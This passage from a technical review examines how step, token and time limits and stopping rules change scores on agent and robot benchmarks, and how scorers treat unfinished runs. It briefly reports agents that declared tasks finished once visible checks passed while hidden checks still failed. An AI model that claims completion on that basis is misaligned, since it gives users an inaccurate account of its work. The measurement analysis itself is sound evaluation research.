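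*SceneActBench* (2026), which tests agents on three-dimensional scenes, scored saved checkpoints of its runs at limits from 10 to 150 steps. Overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points, depending on the model and its settings, and the ranking of the configurations changed as the limit increased. Scores on camera tasks rose by 51 points on average, while scores on tasks with articulated objects changed by between −3.0 and +6.1 points.

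*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests agents on 108 desktop computer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of the tasks at all three limits, using about 37,000 output tokens per task. Two other agents completed more tasks but used more tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 18.2% with about 150,000 tokens per task, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 20.6% with about 224,000. At 37,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 was ahead of both. These token comparisons combine different step limits with different settings for how long the model thinks, so they don't isolate the effect of a cut-off.

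Changing the step limit doesn't always change how agents rank. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) gives an agent the number of steps on the shortest path to its goal plus a few extra. With no extra steps, an agent with no previous experience succeeded 0% of the time, one that had learned skills 7%, and one with earlier examples in its prompt 15%. All three succeeded more often as the allowance grew to six extra steps, and their order stayed the same. However, the experiment covers a narrow range of limits and only one model. It also adjusts each limit to the length of the task, so long tasks don't run out of steps first.

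The token limit can also change whether one long run or several short ones does better. McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed number of tokens among ten independent runs and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs did better than one long run once the total passed about 219,000 tokens. On TerminalBench, the total had to reach between 5 and 10 million tokens, because each run needs enough tokens to make progress. For Claude Opus 4.6, one long run was still better on TerminalBench at the full 10 million. In practice, ten runs are useful only if someone can tell which succeeded.

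### Steps, tokens and minutes

Two agents with the same limit in one unit, such as time, can have very different limits in another, such as tokens. *DecompGym* (2026) asks models to design decomposition algorithms, which split a large problem into smaller ones, and records both working time and tokens. Across eleven models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.47, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models in the same order. Choosing a time limit instead of a token limit would therefore change which models are stopped early.

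Steps are even less comparable, because some agents can take several actions in one step. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 103 steps per task when it could combine actions and 190 when it couldn't. It used the most tokens of any model on the benchmark, but relatively few steps. A tight step limit would favour the setup that combines actions, even though the model is the same.

Scores on the same leaderboard can come from runs with different step limits. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) evaluates 16 agents from the leaderboard of the original OSWorld, a benchmark of shorter desktop tasks. These agents had run with limits of 15, 50 or 100 steps. One agent had a success rate of 41.4% with up to 50 steps, and another had 40.3% with up to 100. At the other end of the table, GPT-4o had 10.6% with up to 15. Part of the gap between the newer and older agents is surely real progress, but readers can't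 tell from the table how much is due to the additional steps.

In *OpenCUA* (2025), which used a revised version of the same benchmark, raising the limit from 15 to 50 steps added 12.7 points to Claude 4 Sonnet's score, but raising it again to 100 lowered the score by 2.4 points. The paper's own agent, OpenCUA-32B, scored 29.7% with 15 steps, 34.1% with 50 and 34.8% with 100. Most of the tasks needed fewer than 50 actions, and agents often wasted the extra ones on repetitive loops.

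### Runs that stop too soon by choice

A higher limit can't help an agent that has already declared itself finished. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 46 command-line tasks with a 90-minute limit. Automatic checks gave partial credit for subtasks, and a run passed if it scored at least 0.95 out of 1. Only 50 of the 782 runs passed.

Li and colleagues classify 660 of the failed runs by how they ended. In 518 (79%), the agent was still working when time ran out. In another 124, the agent chose to stop, and the remaining 18 failed because of errors in the test software. Fourteen of the 124 runs that the agent ended scored 0.75 or more, and Li and colleagues call these false finishes. For example, Kimi K2.7 Code stopped work on one database task with a score of 0.92. The hidden checks covered cases that the visible ones did not, and the agents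 had apparently stopped looking for faults once the visible checks passed.

Half of the 14 false finishes came from a single task, on which seven different models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. That so many models stopped early on the same task suggests that something about the task caused the mistake, so the false finishes are weaker evidence of a general habit than they first appear. Other early exits were far from the goal, such as those of Kimi K2.6, which had an average score of 0.11.

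Without further assumptions, the eventual success rate could be anywhere from 6.4%, the measured rate, to 84%, the rate if every failed run except the 124 early exits would have eventually succeeded. The true rate is probably much closer to 6.4%, since timed-out runs had an average score of only 0.10 to 0.35, depending on the model. But Li and colleagues used only one time limit, and it would take a longer one to show how many of those runs were slow and how many were stuck.

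The model Hy3 averaged 176 minutes per task, almost twice the stated time limit. Either it ran under a different limit or its recorded time includes something that the limit did not cover. In both cases, its score is hard to compare with the others.

GPT-5.5's flat results on *OSWorld 2.0* may have a similar cause. With a limit of 500 steps, it used 95 on average, so even the 150-step limit probably didn't affect most of its runs. In the benchmark's analysis of agent behaviour, every model spent less than 7% of its effort noticing and repairing its own mistakes.

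Asking an agent to continue after it submits an answer can help where a higher token limit can't. In AISI's sweep, a message after each submission invited the agent to improve its answer or try a different approach. Without correctness feedback, the share of runs with at least one correct submission was 8.4 points higher on TerminalBench and 12.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro than the share with a correct first submission. With feedback, the gains were 12.4 and 16.0 points. An evaluation that accepts only the first submission would have counted the runs that succeeded later as failures, even with tens of millions of tokens left.

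### Reaching a goal and keeping it

Those gains depend on a generous scoring rule. McFadyen and colleagues credited a run from its first correct submission onwards, even if the agent later replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. This rule measures reach, so a success curve can never fall as the budget grows.

For runs without feedback, scoring only the last submission, which is closer to what a user would receive, lowered scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then made it worse. There was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro because models kept their correct answers. A higher limit can therefore improve the final answer less than it improves the best answer, or even make the final answer worse.

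Sweeps that score the state at the cut-off can show such losses. The articulated-object scores in *SceneActBench* fell by up to 3 points as the limit rose. Claude 4 Sonnet's drop of 2.4 points between 50 and 100 steps may be another case, although it is small enough to be due to chance. *OpenCUA* also cites loops and poor decisions about when to stop as causes.

A score at the cut-off still doesn't test respond or settle, because nobody watches what happens afterwards. For most tasks in these sweeps, watching longer seems unnecessary, because a captured flag stays captured and a correct proof stays correct. *OSWorld 2.0* comes somewhat closer to testing respond, since in 10 of its 108 tasks new messages arrive while the agent is working and may change what it has to do. But it checks only the final state, and the number of messages doesn't grow with the step limit.

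When an agent repairs a live service, extra tokens give it more chances to find a repair, while extra observation time gives a bad repair longer to fail and so can lower the score even if the agent's actions are identical. A sweep for settle would therefore have to vary the two limits separately, which none of these experiments does. It could, for example, give every agent the same budget and check the service one hour, one day and one week after the agent has finished.

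## Time-limit and stopping-rule experiments with robots

A robot told to pick up a mug may lift it, drop it and lift it again before the episode ends. Whether it passes depends on when the evaluator stops the run, and on whether the mug must be off the table at the last step or only at some point during the run. Robotics papers differ on both choices, and several have measured how much these affect the results.

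### Success once and success at end

The *Setup* page of the documentation for ManiSkill, a robot simulator, defines two success scores. *Success once* means the task was successful at any point in the episode, and *success at end* means it was successful at the final step.

Success once checks whether the goal state, g, holds at any recorded step. This is F g, or reach under the neutral view. Success at end checks whether g holds in the last state. On a finite trace, this is also all that FG g requires, so success-at-end scores can look like a test of settle even though they check only a single step.

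A run that succeeds at the end has also succeeded at least once, so the score for succeeding at least once is never lower than the score for succeeding at the end. The difference is the share of runs that reached the goal but were no longer there when the evaluator stopped.

Suppose 100 robots each have 100 steps to pick up a mug, and 60 of them pick it up and still hold it at step 100. If the same runs continue to step 200, 10 more robots pick up their mugs and keep them, while 15 of the first 60 drop theirs for good. Success once rises from 60% to 70%, and success at end falls from 60% to 55%. Extending the runs can never lower success once, because the longer recording still contains every earlier success. Success at end can rise or fall, because some runs enter the goal state and others leave it.

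This argument needs the same runs at both limits, because success once can fall by chance between fresh sets of runs.

The two scores are equal if the evaluator ends each run at its first success, because the last recorded state is the successful one. To distinguish them, ManiSkill recommends continuing every run to the same final step, without resetting the environment on success or failure.

### Robots that undo their own success

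In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) compared the two stopping rules on simulated household robot tasks. The pick task, for example, requires the robot to lift a named object by at least 1 cm. They tested the π models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, both for a fixed 300 steps and under "oracle termination", which stops a run as soon as it succeeds. The models sometimes reached a successful state and then undid it before the 300 steps were over. Oracle termination prevents this by relying on the simulator to detect success, whereas a robot in a real kitchen has to detect for itself that it has finished.

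On the pick task, π0, the oldest of the three models, averaged 4.63 grasp-and-release transitions before succeeding, with a median of 3. π0-FAST averaged 2.02 and π0.5 averaged 2.65, both with a median of 1. Kim and colleagues present these counts alongside the undone successes, but the releases happened before the first success, so they are evidence of retrying. Raising the time limit gives a clumsy policy more chances to reach the goal by retrying, but also more chances to undo its success afterwards.

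The average for π0 also covers only successful episodes, so it leaves out any that needed more attempts than 300 steps allowed. The mean is well above the median, so some successes took many attempts. A shorter limit would probably turn those into failures first. The benchmark gave a competing family of models, CAP, only 50 steps, because CAP normally relies on a separate model to supervise its retries and the baseline tests left that model out. A comparison between the two families therefore partly reflects their different limits and the missing retries.

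*ManiSkill-HAB* (2024), a benchmark of household rearrangement tasks, reports both scores. The table shows results for three policies, each run for 1,000 episodes on picking up the same object.

| Policy | Success once | Success at end | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, trained on this object | 82.3% | 72.5% | 9.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, trained on all objects | 79.0% | 60.8% | 18.2 |
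| Imitation learning | 72.6% | 70.6% | 2.0 |

The imitation policy comes last on "success once", six points behind the policy trained on all objects, but it beats that policy by ten points on "success at end". With 1,000 episodes per policy, neither gap is likely to be due to chance. The choice between these two policies therefore depends on which metric is used.

*Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023) gives a reason to prefer success at end. Its robots push or lift a cube to a target, and a pushed cube is much more likely to slide through the target by accident than to stop there. The benchmark therefore counts a run as successful if the cube is at the target when the episode ends. It also reports success once, which it calls "transient success", because a learning algorithm may get useful information even from runs where the cube reached the target and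 then left it. A third score is the fraction of time steps the cube spends at the target. Like the service's uptime in the twelve-step example, this is the chance of passing if the evaluator picks the cut-off at random.

Researchers still use both conventions. *SOLE-R1* (2026) counts success at any step, including a brief lift of an object, and describes this as consistent with earlier work on online reinforcement learning. The *Logs and Results* documentation page for RLinf, a training toolkit, describes the success-once metric simply as the "task success rate". *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) requires every condition to hold at the end of the run, including, for a grasp, that the robot has let go of the object. A reader who compares "success rates" across such papers may be comparing F g with g in the last state.

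Checking only the last step can count a run as a success when the object is about to fall. The original *ManiSkill* (2021) benchmark addressed this by requiring a door, drawer or chair to stay still for a while after reaching its target. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses a holding time at the end of the run. In its lifting task, the object must stay within 5 cm of its goal position throughout the last second of a five-second episode.

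In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), the simulation continues for 60 control steps after the policy ends its run, or 120 in a task with gears, before the scorer checks the goal. This gives a badly balanced object time to fall without giving the robot extra time to fix it. However, 60 steps is a short test of whether an object has settled.

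### Passing the goal and stopping there

In navigation, the gap between the success rate and the oracle success rate depends mostly on whether the agent stops at the right moment. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives the standard definition of success rate as the share of runs that end within a set distance of the goal, typically 3 metres. The oracle success rate is the share that come within that distance at any step. *NavQ* (2025) describes it as the success rate under an "oracle stop policy", where the agent takes the same path but is stopped at the right moment. In one test, the best version of *NavQ*'s agent scored 60.5% on oracle success and 53.2% on ordinary success, a gap of about seven points.

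The gap between reaching a goal and ending there can be much wider. *Structure over Reasoning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. One version never chose to stop, so it always walked until it hit the limit of 40 steps. It passed within 3 metres of the goal in 77.4% of episodes but ended within that distance in only 21.0%.

The 77.4% may overstate how often the agent found the goal on purpose, because an agent that keeps walking will pass many places by accident. Given enough steps, an agent wandering at random through a small building would eventually get close to every reachable point, and its oracle success rate would approach 100%. A high oracle success rate under a generous step limit is therefore weak evidence that the agent knew where it was going.

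Adding a stopping procedure doubled the success rate to 42.1% and roughly halved the number of steps. When the model signals a stop, the agent stops only if its current position looks about as promising as the best one it has visited. If it has not stopped when steps run short, it walks back to that best position. The agent keeps exploring only while T − t > c + 1, where T is the step limit, t is the number of steps used, and c is the number of moves needed to walk back. Another exploring move uses one step and lengthens the way back by at most one move under the benchmark's movement rules, so the agent always has enough steps left to return.

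This agent plans for its cut-off, which makes sense when only its final position counts. Under oracle success, walking back would be pointless because the earlier visit would already count as a success.

An agent can also pass because its budget happens to run out in the right place. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 navigation episodes, which ended as follows:

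| How the run ended | Within 3 m of the goal | Farther away |
|---|---|---|
| The system accepted the agent's decision to stop | 18 | 3 |
| The action budget ran out | 8 | 21 |

The reported success rate of 52% counts all 26 runs that ended near the goal, but only 18 of them (36% of all episodes) included an accepted decision to stop. In one of the other eight, the agent was 0.68 metres from the goal when its budget ran out, and its last decision was to keep moving forward. With a larger budget, it might have recognised the goal or walked past it. The 52% is correct as a measure of how often the agent ended near the goal, but the eight runs without an accepted stop account for 16 percentage points of it, and that part depends on when the cut-off came.

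### Did more time make a robot worse?

*MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) varied the time limit for a robot arm controlled by a general-purpose vision-language model. The model uses camera images to propose short movements, such as 12 mm forward. The test used three groups of ten simulated tasks.

| Time limit | Goal tasks | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Average success | Mean time per run |
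|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 s | 40% | 70% | 90% | 66.7% | 159.8 s |
| 450 s | 50% | 70% | 80% | 66.7% | 210.0 s |
| 900 s | 40% | 60% | 50% | 50.0% | 320.0 s |
| 3,600 s | 50% | 60% | 70% | 60.0% | 296.4 s |

Success appears to drop by a quarter, from 66.7% to 50.0%, when the limit rises from 450 to 900 seconds. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, but every figure for a group of tasks is a multiple of 10%, and the 450-second results match an experiment that the paper says used a single seed. This suggests one run per task, or 30 runs at each limit, so the number of successes would have dropped from 20 to 15.

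Such a difference could easily be due to chance. If the limit had no effect, two independent sets of 30 runs would differ by at least five successes about 24% of the time. Comparing the results task by task couldn't settle the question either. In the clearest possible case, five tasks changed from success to failure and none changed the other way, but if each direction were equally likely, all five would go the same way one time in 16. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 67% to 50%, an evaluator would need roughly 130 runs at each limit.

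The running times also show that the batches differed for reasons unrelated to the limit. Runs averaged 320 seconds with a 900-second limit but 296 seconds with a 3,600-second limit, and letting the same runs continue for longer can't shorten them.

If the scoring uses "success once", the extra time can't have caused the drop, unless the robot behaved differently from the start because its time limit was longer. If it uses "success at end", the robot may have undone finished work in the extra minutes, as the π models sometimes did, but 30 runs are too few to tell.

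Li, Song and colleagues conclude that extra time alone does not consistently improve task completion. This is a fair reading of the table, but it does not mean that longer limits do harm. They also point out that the 300-second limit matched the success rate of the 450-second limit and cut the average running time by 24%. That makes it a reasonable choice for saving time, though with 30 runs a real ten-point drop in success rate could easily have gone unnoticed.

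### Limits that cut off slow planners and slow movers

A time limit can stop a run for reasons unrelated to how well the robot moves. *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested RoboHarness-Zero, a system in which a vision-language model supervises a separate model that controls the robot. The main experiment covered 200 simulated kitchen scenes. Ten runs ended early because the supervising model exceeded a 180-second limit on planning, and the scorer counted all ten as failures. When the researchers repeated those ten scenes with a 600-second limit, two succeeded, raising the total from 139 successes (69.5%) to 141 (70.5%).

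The reruns are defensible, even though repeating only failed runs usually inflates a score by giving failures a second chance without retesting the successes. The researchers repeated every run that had hit the planning limit, and none of those runs had been able to finish its first attempt. The other 190 runs never hit the limit, so a higher one would not have changed them. The 141 successes are therefore a fair estimate of the score with a 600-second planning limit for all 200 scenes. Before the reruns, the ten unknown outcomes could have put that score anywhere between 139 and 149. Eight of the ten failed again, so slow planning was probably not their only problem.

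Step limits also seem to explain few failures in these kitchen tasks. In an earlier test of the robot-control model without supervision, Shen and colleagues examined 193 of 893 failed runs. They estimate that in only 3.7% of failures, the robot ran out of steps while still making progress. More time may have fixed a larger share, because they labelled each run by its earliest visible error, even if the robot might have recovered later. In 38% of failures, the robot fumbled a task it had completed in other trials, and another attempt might sometimes have worked.

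RoboHarness-Zero ends each episode as soon as the simulator detects success, so its score measures whether the robot succeeded at least once. Its successful runs don't show whether the result would have lasted.

Whether an episode reaches a real-time limit depends on the speed of the model as well as on the robot. In the RoboHarness-Zero experiment, waiting for the supervising model took 87% of the running time, while the average episode contained only 57 seconds of simulated motion. In *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026), a study of navigation agents, an unstable connection to the Qwen models caused many of their episodes to reach a 2,400-second timeout and affected their success rates. Those failures are weak evidence of how well the models navigate. Counting simulated seconds or control steps avoids this problem, although the evaluator may still want a separate limit on waiting time.

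Even a limit in simulated seconds can rule out a slower way of doing the task. In *HITCH*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to control a humanoid robot that stops to look and measure between movements. The table compares the official time limits of SIMPLE, a humanoid benchmark, with the times the robot needed in its successful episodes.

| Task | Official limit | Mean time | Middle 80% of times |
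|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a box from a low table (BendPick) | 8 s | 16.3 s | 16.1–16.3 s |
| Pass a box from hand to hand (Handover) | 16 s | 31.4 s | 29.8–38.0 s |
| Carry a box between tables | 24 s | 31.6 s | 30.7–32.0 s |
| Walk to a low table and pick | 16 s | 14.0 s | 13.9–14.0 s |
| Walk to a table and pick | 16 s | 12.3 s | 12.0–13.4 s |
| Grasp a can | 27 s | 14.2 s | 14.1–14.4 s |

In the first three tasks, more than 90% of the robot's successes came after the official limit. Lu and colleagues raised the limit to 45 seconds for every SIMPLE task, and this version of the robot succeeded in 98.9% of 180 episodes. If the evaluator had stopped the same runs at the official limits, the score would have been about 50%, because the three slow tasks make up half of the episodes. On a second benchmark, HumanoidArena, they raised the limits to 60 seconds from a range of 18 to 36 seconds.

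In the BendPick task, the robot needs the extra seconds to reposition itself. It starts right beside the table, with the table's near edge below its camera's view, so it steps back to see the edge and then forward again to grasp the box. According to Lu and colleagues, the official limits match the speed of the policies these benchmarks usually evaluate, which act at high frequency. An eight-second limit is therefore based on how other robots work, and a user waiting for the box may not care about the extra seconds. All the agents in their own comparison had the longer limits, but comparing the 98.9% with scores that other groups obtained under the official limits would be unfair. A faster policy might also do better with 45 seconds, because it could use the extra time to retry.

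The original *ManiSkill* benchmark counted any run longer than 200 steps as unsuccessful, on the grounds that 200 steps were enough to solve the task. Such a limit may be generous for the policies its designers had in mind but too short for a different kind of robot. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines failure as not reaching the success threshold within the horizon. Under that definition, the humanoid's 16-second pick fails with the official limit and succeeds with the new one, even though the robot moves in the same way.

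### What a time limit does to training

Mistaking a time limit for the end of the task can damage training as well as scoring, as Pardo and colleagues showed in 2017. Let V be an algorithm's estimate of the future reward from a state, with later rewards counting for less. After an ordinary step with reward r, the algorithm moves V towards r + γV′, where V′ is the estimate for the next state and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. After a step that ends the task, it moves V towards r alone.

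Suppose a walking robot earns 1 point per step and never falls, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The correct value of its steady walk is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The experimenter resets the robot every 200 steps, and the algorithm treats each reset as the end of the task. If the robot can't observe how much time is left, the last step before a reset looks like any other, but its update leaves out all future reward. With one such update in every 200, the estimate settles where V = 1 + 0.99 × (199/200) × V, at about 67. Resetting every 20 steps would lower the estimate to about 17, even though the robot would walk equally well.

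If the algorithm treats the reset as a truncation, it includes the value of the next state at every step, and the estimate returns to 100. If the task itself ends after 200 steps, the lower values are correct near the end, and the agent needs to observe the remaining time to tell an early stride from a late one.

Gymnasium's separate "terminated" and "truncated" signals let a training program distinguish the two cases. ManiSkill follows the same interface and, after every step, returns a true-or-false value for each signal in each simulation running in parallel.

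*DRL-Based Pose Control for Double-Ackermann Robots Under Actuation Uncertainties* (2026) uses these terms differently, describing an episode as terminating when the robot succeeds or reaches the maximum time, and as truncated when the robot leaves its workspace. A training program that followed this wording literally would give a robot no credit for future reward if it ran out of time one step from its target, but would credit a robot that left the workspace with the reward it might have earned later.

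## How published benchmarks and trace checkers score unfinished runs

Bouke's audit found that most agent safety evaluations don't separate running out of budget from failing. To find out how many failed runs hit a limit, a reader has to search the methods section, the appendix or the code. Two robot benchmarks and two tools that check agents against temporal-logic rules document their procedures in enough detail to work out how they score an unfinished run. Their designers probably didn't intend some of the consequences.

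### A limit based on demonstrations

In *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) present Mind2Act World, a set of 30 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. They test end-to-end policies, which learn from demonstrations to turn camera images directly into movements. They also test agents, which are general-purpose models that control the robot through tools, such as one that moves the gripper to a given position.

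Each task has three difficulty levels, and each level comes with 50 demonstrations by a scripted controller that can read the simulator's state. The time limit for a policy is 1.2 times the 90th percentile of the demonstrations' durations. For example, if 90% of the demonstrations take at most 25 seconds, a policy gets 30 seconds. The limits range from about 6 seconds to 7 minutes.

This is a better basis than a round number because the limit grows with the task, so long tasks don't automatically run out of time first. At least 90% of the demonstrations would also fit within it. But the scripted controller knows where everything is and rarely needs a second attempt. On the 25-second task, a policy that works at the same pace has five seconds left, enough for perhaps one more grasp.

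Agents get four times as much simulated time as policies, and at most 150 decisions. Which limit an agent reaches first depends on the task. The longest time limit is 1,682 simulated seconds, and an agent on that task will run out of decisions first unless each one takes more than 11 seconds of motion on average. The shortest is 25 seconds, so time will almost certainly run out first.

The two leaderboards therefore measure success under different deadlines. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 34.6% of its episodes, and the best policy, InternW0, succeeded in 8.7%. Part of that gap may come from the fourfold difference in deadlines. Huang and colleagues rank the two groups separately for reasons like this.

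The simulation pauses while a model computes, so that time doesn't count towards these limits. Runs also have real-time limits of two hours for policies and six for agents. Huang and colleagues call these safety stops, not task limits, but a run that hits one gets the same score as any other unfinished run. They repeat a run only if the infrastructure failed.

Every run that hits a limit counts as a failure, and the leaderboards combine these unfinished runs with other kinds of failure. In one task, the robot carries loose balls on a tray, and the run fails if a ball leaves its marked circle, even if it rolls back, so extra time could not help. The hardest version of a cooking task requires the robot to turn down the stove within two seconds of the pot reaching 80 °C. That deadline is part of the task, so missing it is informative whatever the overall limit. A run can also fail because the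 agent gives up. A separate diagnosis of three systems attributes their failures to reasoning, physical execution or a combination of the two, and a robot that was merely slow doesn't clearly belong to any of these categories.

The published scores give indirect evidence of how close the failed runs were to succeeding. On the tasks that combine reasoning and execution, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 12.0% of 300 episodes. Its average task score, which gives partial credit and equals 100 only for a success, was 13.3, so the failed runs must have averaged about 1.5 points out of 100. Without a count of timeouts, the eventual success rate for these episodes could in principle be anywhere from 12% to 100%, but scores this low suggest that few runs were nearly finished. The strength of this evidence depends on how generously each task awards partial credit.

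The 95% confidence interval for the 12.0%, about 9% to 16%, reflects only sampling error, not the effect of the limit.

### A step counter that always shows the limit

*MANIPSCOPE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robots follow changed instructions, such as picking up the smaller of two blocks. Runs are limited to 600 action calls in seven of the benchmark's 48 simulated scenes and 1,000 in the other 41. Each call sends one movement target to the robot's controller. The evaluation settings list these limits without explaining them. A separate study in the paper stops each run after 256 calls in a scene whose normal limit is 1,000.

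The evaluator records success the first time the success condition holds and counts timeouts as failures. The score is therefore a form of "success once", although the conditions exclude many accidental passes. For example, a placed object must be free of the gripper, supported and almost still. In one task, the robot must lift a pot and put it on a pad. The evaluator stores the pot's greatest height, so the lift can happen at any earlier time, but the pot must be on the pad when the evaluator declares success.

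Agents also have limits of 120 model calls and 3,300 seconds of real time. For three of the five agents, Li and colleagues didn't count time spent waiting for the model towards the 3,300 seconds, so that a run wouldn't be cut off merely because a model responded slowly. They did count it for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 4 Argon's episodes lasted 2,826 seconds on average, of which about 1,920 were spent on the model. If that time had counted, some of its runs would probably have hit the limit.

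The results also include a step counter, but it doesn't show which runs ran out of steps. Li and colleagues explain that the software sets the counter to the step limit both when an agent finishes and when it exhausts its budget, and they warn that the values don't count executed actions. The counter averages 942 for all five agents, although their success rates range from 24% to 77%.

The number 942 is the average limit, since (7 × 600 + 41 × 1,000)/48 = 941.7. No run can exceed its limit, so the average can be this high only if the counter was at or very near the limit in nearly every run, including the successful ones. Anyone using the counter to identify truncated runs would conclude that every agent had timed out in every run. A separate field for the reason a run stopped, like Gymnasium's "truncated" signal, would prevent this mistake.

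Li and colleagues do report those reasons for a smaller study of 45 runs per agent:

| How the run ended | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 31 | 16 |
| "Finish" | 8 | 27 |
| Step limit | 5 | 0 |
| Model-call limit | 1 | 0 |
| Real-time limit | 0 | 2 |

These counts put tighter bounds on eventual success than a success rate alone does. If the runs that ended with "finish" remain failures, GPT-6 Astra's eventual success rate on these 45 runs is between 69% and 82%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's is between 36% and 40%. With only the number of passes and failures, the upper bound would be 100% for both.

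The "finish" category includes runs that the software ended after repeated failed requests to the model. Those agents didn't choose to stop, so an evaluator should treat their outcomes as unknown. Splitting the category in two would show how much these unknown outcomes widen the bounds, especially for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had 27 such runs.

For the policies, the benchmark's records show that many failures were already final before the limit. Under the usual success rule, the first object to move more than 5 cm must be the target. If the robot moves a wrong object first, the run can't succeed, however long it continues. Li and colleagues classify 9,587 failed runs on eleven scenes by which objects moved that far:

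| Objects moved more than 5 cm | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Only a wrong object | 38.4% |
| Both a wrong object and the target | 46.1% |
| Only the target | 3.0% |
| Neither | 12.4% |

In the first row, the failure was final in every scene except one, which has a more lenient rule. At most about 63% of the failures could therefore still have been open when the run stopped. The true share may be much lower, because the log doesn't record which object moved first for the failures in the second row. Recording the order would settle many of those cases and let the evaluator stop such runs early.

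### Tool-call rules on a trace that stopped early

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks whether language-model agents follow a required procedure when they use tools. A trace lists each tool call's name, arguments, result and position, but not the reason the run stopped. The compliance score is the weighted share of constraints that the trace satisfies.

The logic uses finite-trace semantics with the strong next operator, so the scorer treats a run that ran out of budget as complete.

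Suppose an agent must list some files, process them and write a report, with one tool call for each step. The benchmark gives 4 points for making the whole sequence of calls in order, 3 for each neighbouring pair in order, and 3 for each tool called the correct number of times. The total is 19 points, leaving out the constraints on arguments. An agent that reaches its limit just before the report loses 4 points for the sequence, 3 for the second pair and 3 for the missing call, so it scores 9/19, or 47%. An agent that chooses to finish without writing a report gets the same score.

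The limit is 10d + 10 tool calls, where d is the difficulty level from 1 to 5. Some generated tasks would have needed more than 200 calls, and Elkoussy and Perez removed every task that needed more than 50. This prevents the limit from making a task impossible, but it also excludes the longest tasks, where limits usually matter most.

The remaining tasks vary widely in how much room they leave for error. At level 1, the longest tasks need about 10 calls and the limit is 20. At level 4, the longest need about 45 and the limit is 50, so an agent that makes six unnecessary calls can't finish.

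In one experiment, the reported call counts don't fit this limit. Elkoussy and Perez fine-tuned a small model to follow procedures and compared it with the original on the full benchmark. On one group of tasks, the fine-tuned model averaged 10.0 calls and the original averaged 64.0, but the limit is never above 60. Either the original model's runs had a different limit, or the limit and the average count different calls. If those runs had a limit, many of them may have hit it, and it would help to know how many.

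The software can also use the same rules to block a tool call before it happens. It blocks a call only if the call would violate a constraint in a way that no continuation could repair, and it checks "eventually" constraints only at the end of the run. In three-valued monitoring, a trace with such an irreparable violation is called a bad prefix. The continuations here are further finite lists of tool calls, so the method doesn't apply infinite-trace rules to finite traces.

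An implementation has to distinguish a constraint that is false for now from one that can no longer be satisfied. "Call this tool exactly three times" is false after one call, but two more calls would satisfy it. Only a fourth call makes the violation final. A program that confused the two cases would block the agent's first correct step.

In one setting, called soft-block, the software ends a run after three violations of the same constraint. The scorer then also penalises the agent for the calls it never had the chance to make. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an average compliance of 0.867 when the software only blocked calls and issued warnings, but 0.530 under soft-block. Elkoussy and Perez attribute such drops to the agent losing the chance to recover. The scoring rule also causes part of the drop, because a shorter trace has more missing calls. In the results table, soft-block had the lowest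 score of the three settings for three of the seven models, although the number given in the text is four.

Elkoussy and Perez give an example of a requirement their language can express, that every search must eventually be followed by a citation, G(search → F cite). This requirement has the form of respond, but none of the six groups of constraints in their benchmark has the form of respond or settle. The groups cover the choice of tools, their arguments, their order and the number of calls.

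In this language's formal definitions, "Called(search)" is true at every step if the agent calls the search tool anywhere in the trace. The response formula G(Called(search) → F Called(cite)) is therefore true whenever both calls occur, even if the agent cites a source first and searches afterwards. A correct version needs a predicate about the current step, which the language lets users define.

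The language also has a built-in deadline that requires one tool call to follow another within a given number of calls, but it applies only to the first use of the triggering tool. An agent that cites a source promptly after its first search but not after its next five searches would therefore pass.

Another constraint requires that every name, file path or number in the agent's answer appear in some tool output. A refusal passes automatically because it contains nothing to check, which Elkoussy and Perez list as a limitation. A run cut off before the agent answered would also pass if the scorer treated the missing answer as an empty one. Short runs have the same advantage on requirements such as "never hits a person".

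### Household safety rules with an "eventually"

*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests household agents against safety rules in simulated homes. It checks whether an agent can translate a rule from English into temporal logic, whether its plan obeys the rule, and whether its actions in the simulation do.

Zhan and colleagues restrict themselves to safety rules that current household simulators can support. This excludes rules that need more detailed physics, such as those about heat exposure, and rules that need accurate timing and event scheduling, such as "turn the oven off within ten minutes". They sample the agent's behaviour instead of verifying all of it, because realistic homes have too many possible states and there is no workable probability model of a language model's outputs. Their method can therefore find violations but can't prove there are none.

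"Safety" has its everyday meaning here, not the technical one. Some of the rules forbid a state, such as having paper next to a lit stove. Others concern the order of events, such as "if the stove is on, it must eventually be turned off". That rule's formula, G(on → F off), is an instance of respond, so it is a liveness property. Without a usable clock, the rule has no deadline, so an agent passes even if it leaves the stove on until the last step of a long task. Neither type of rule includes settle.

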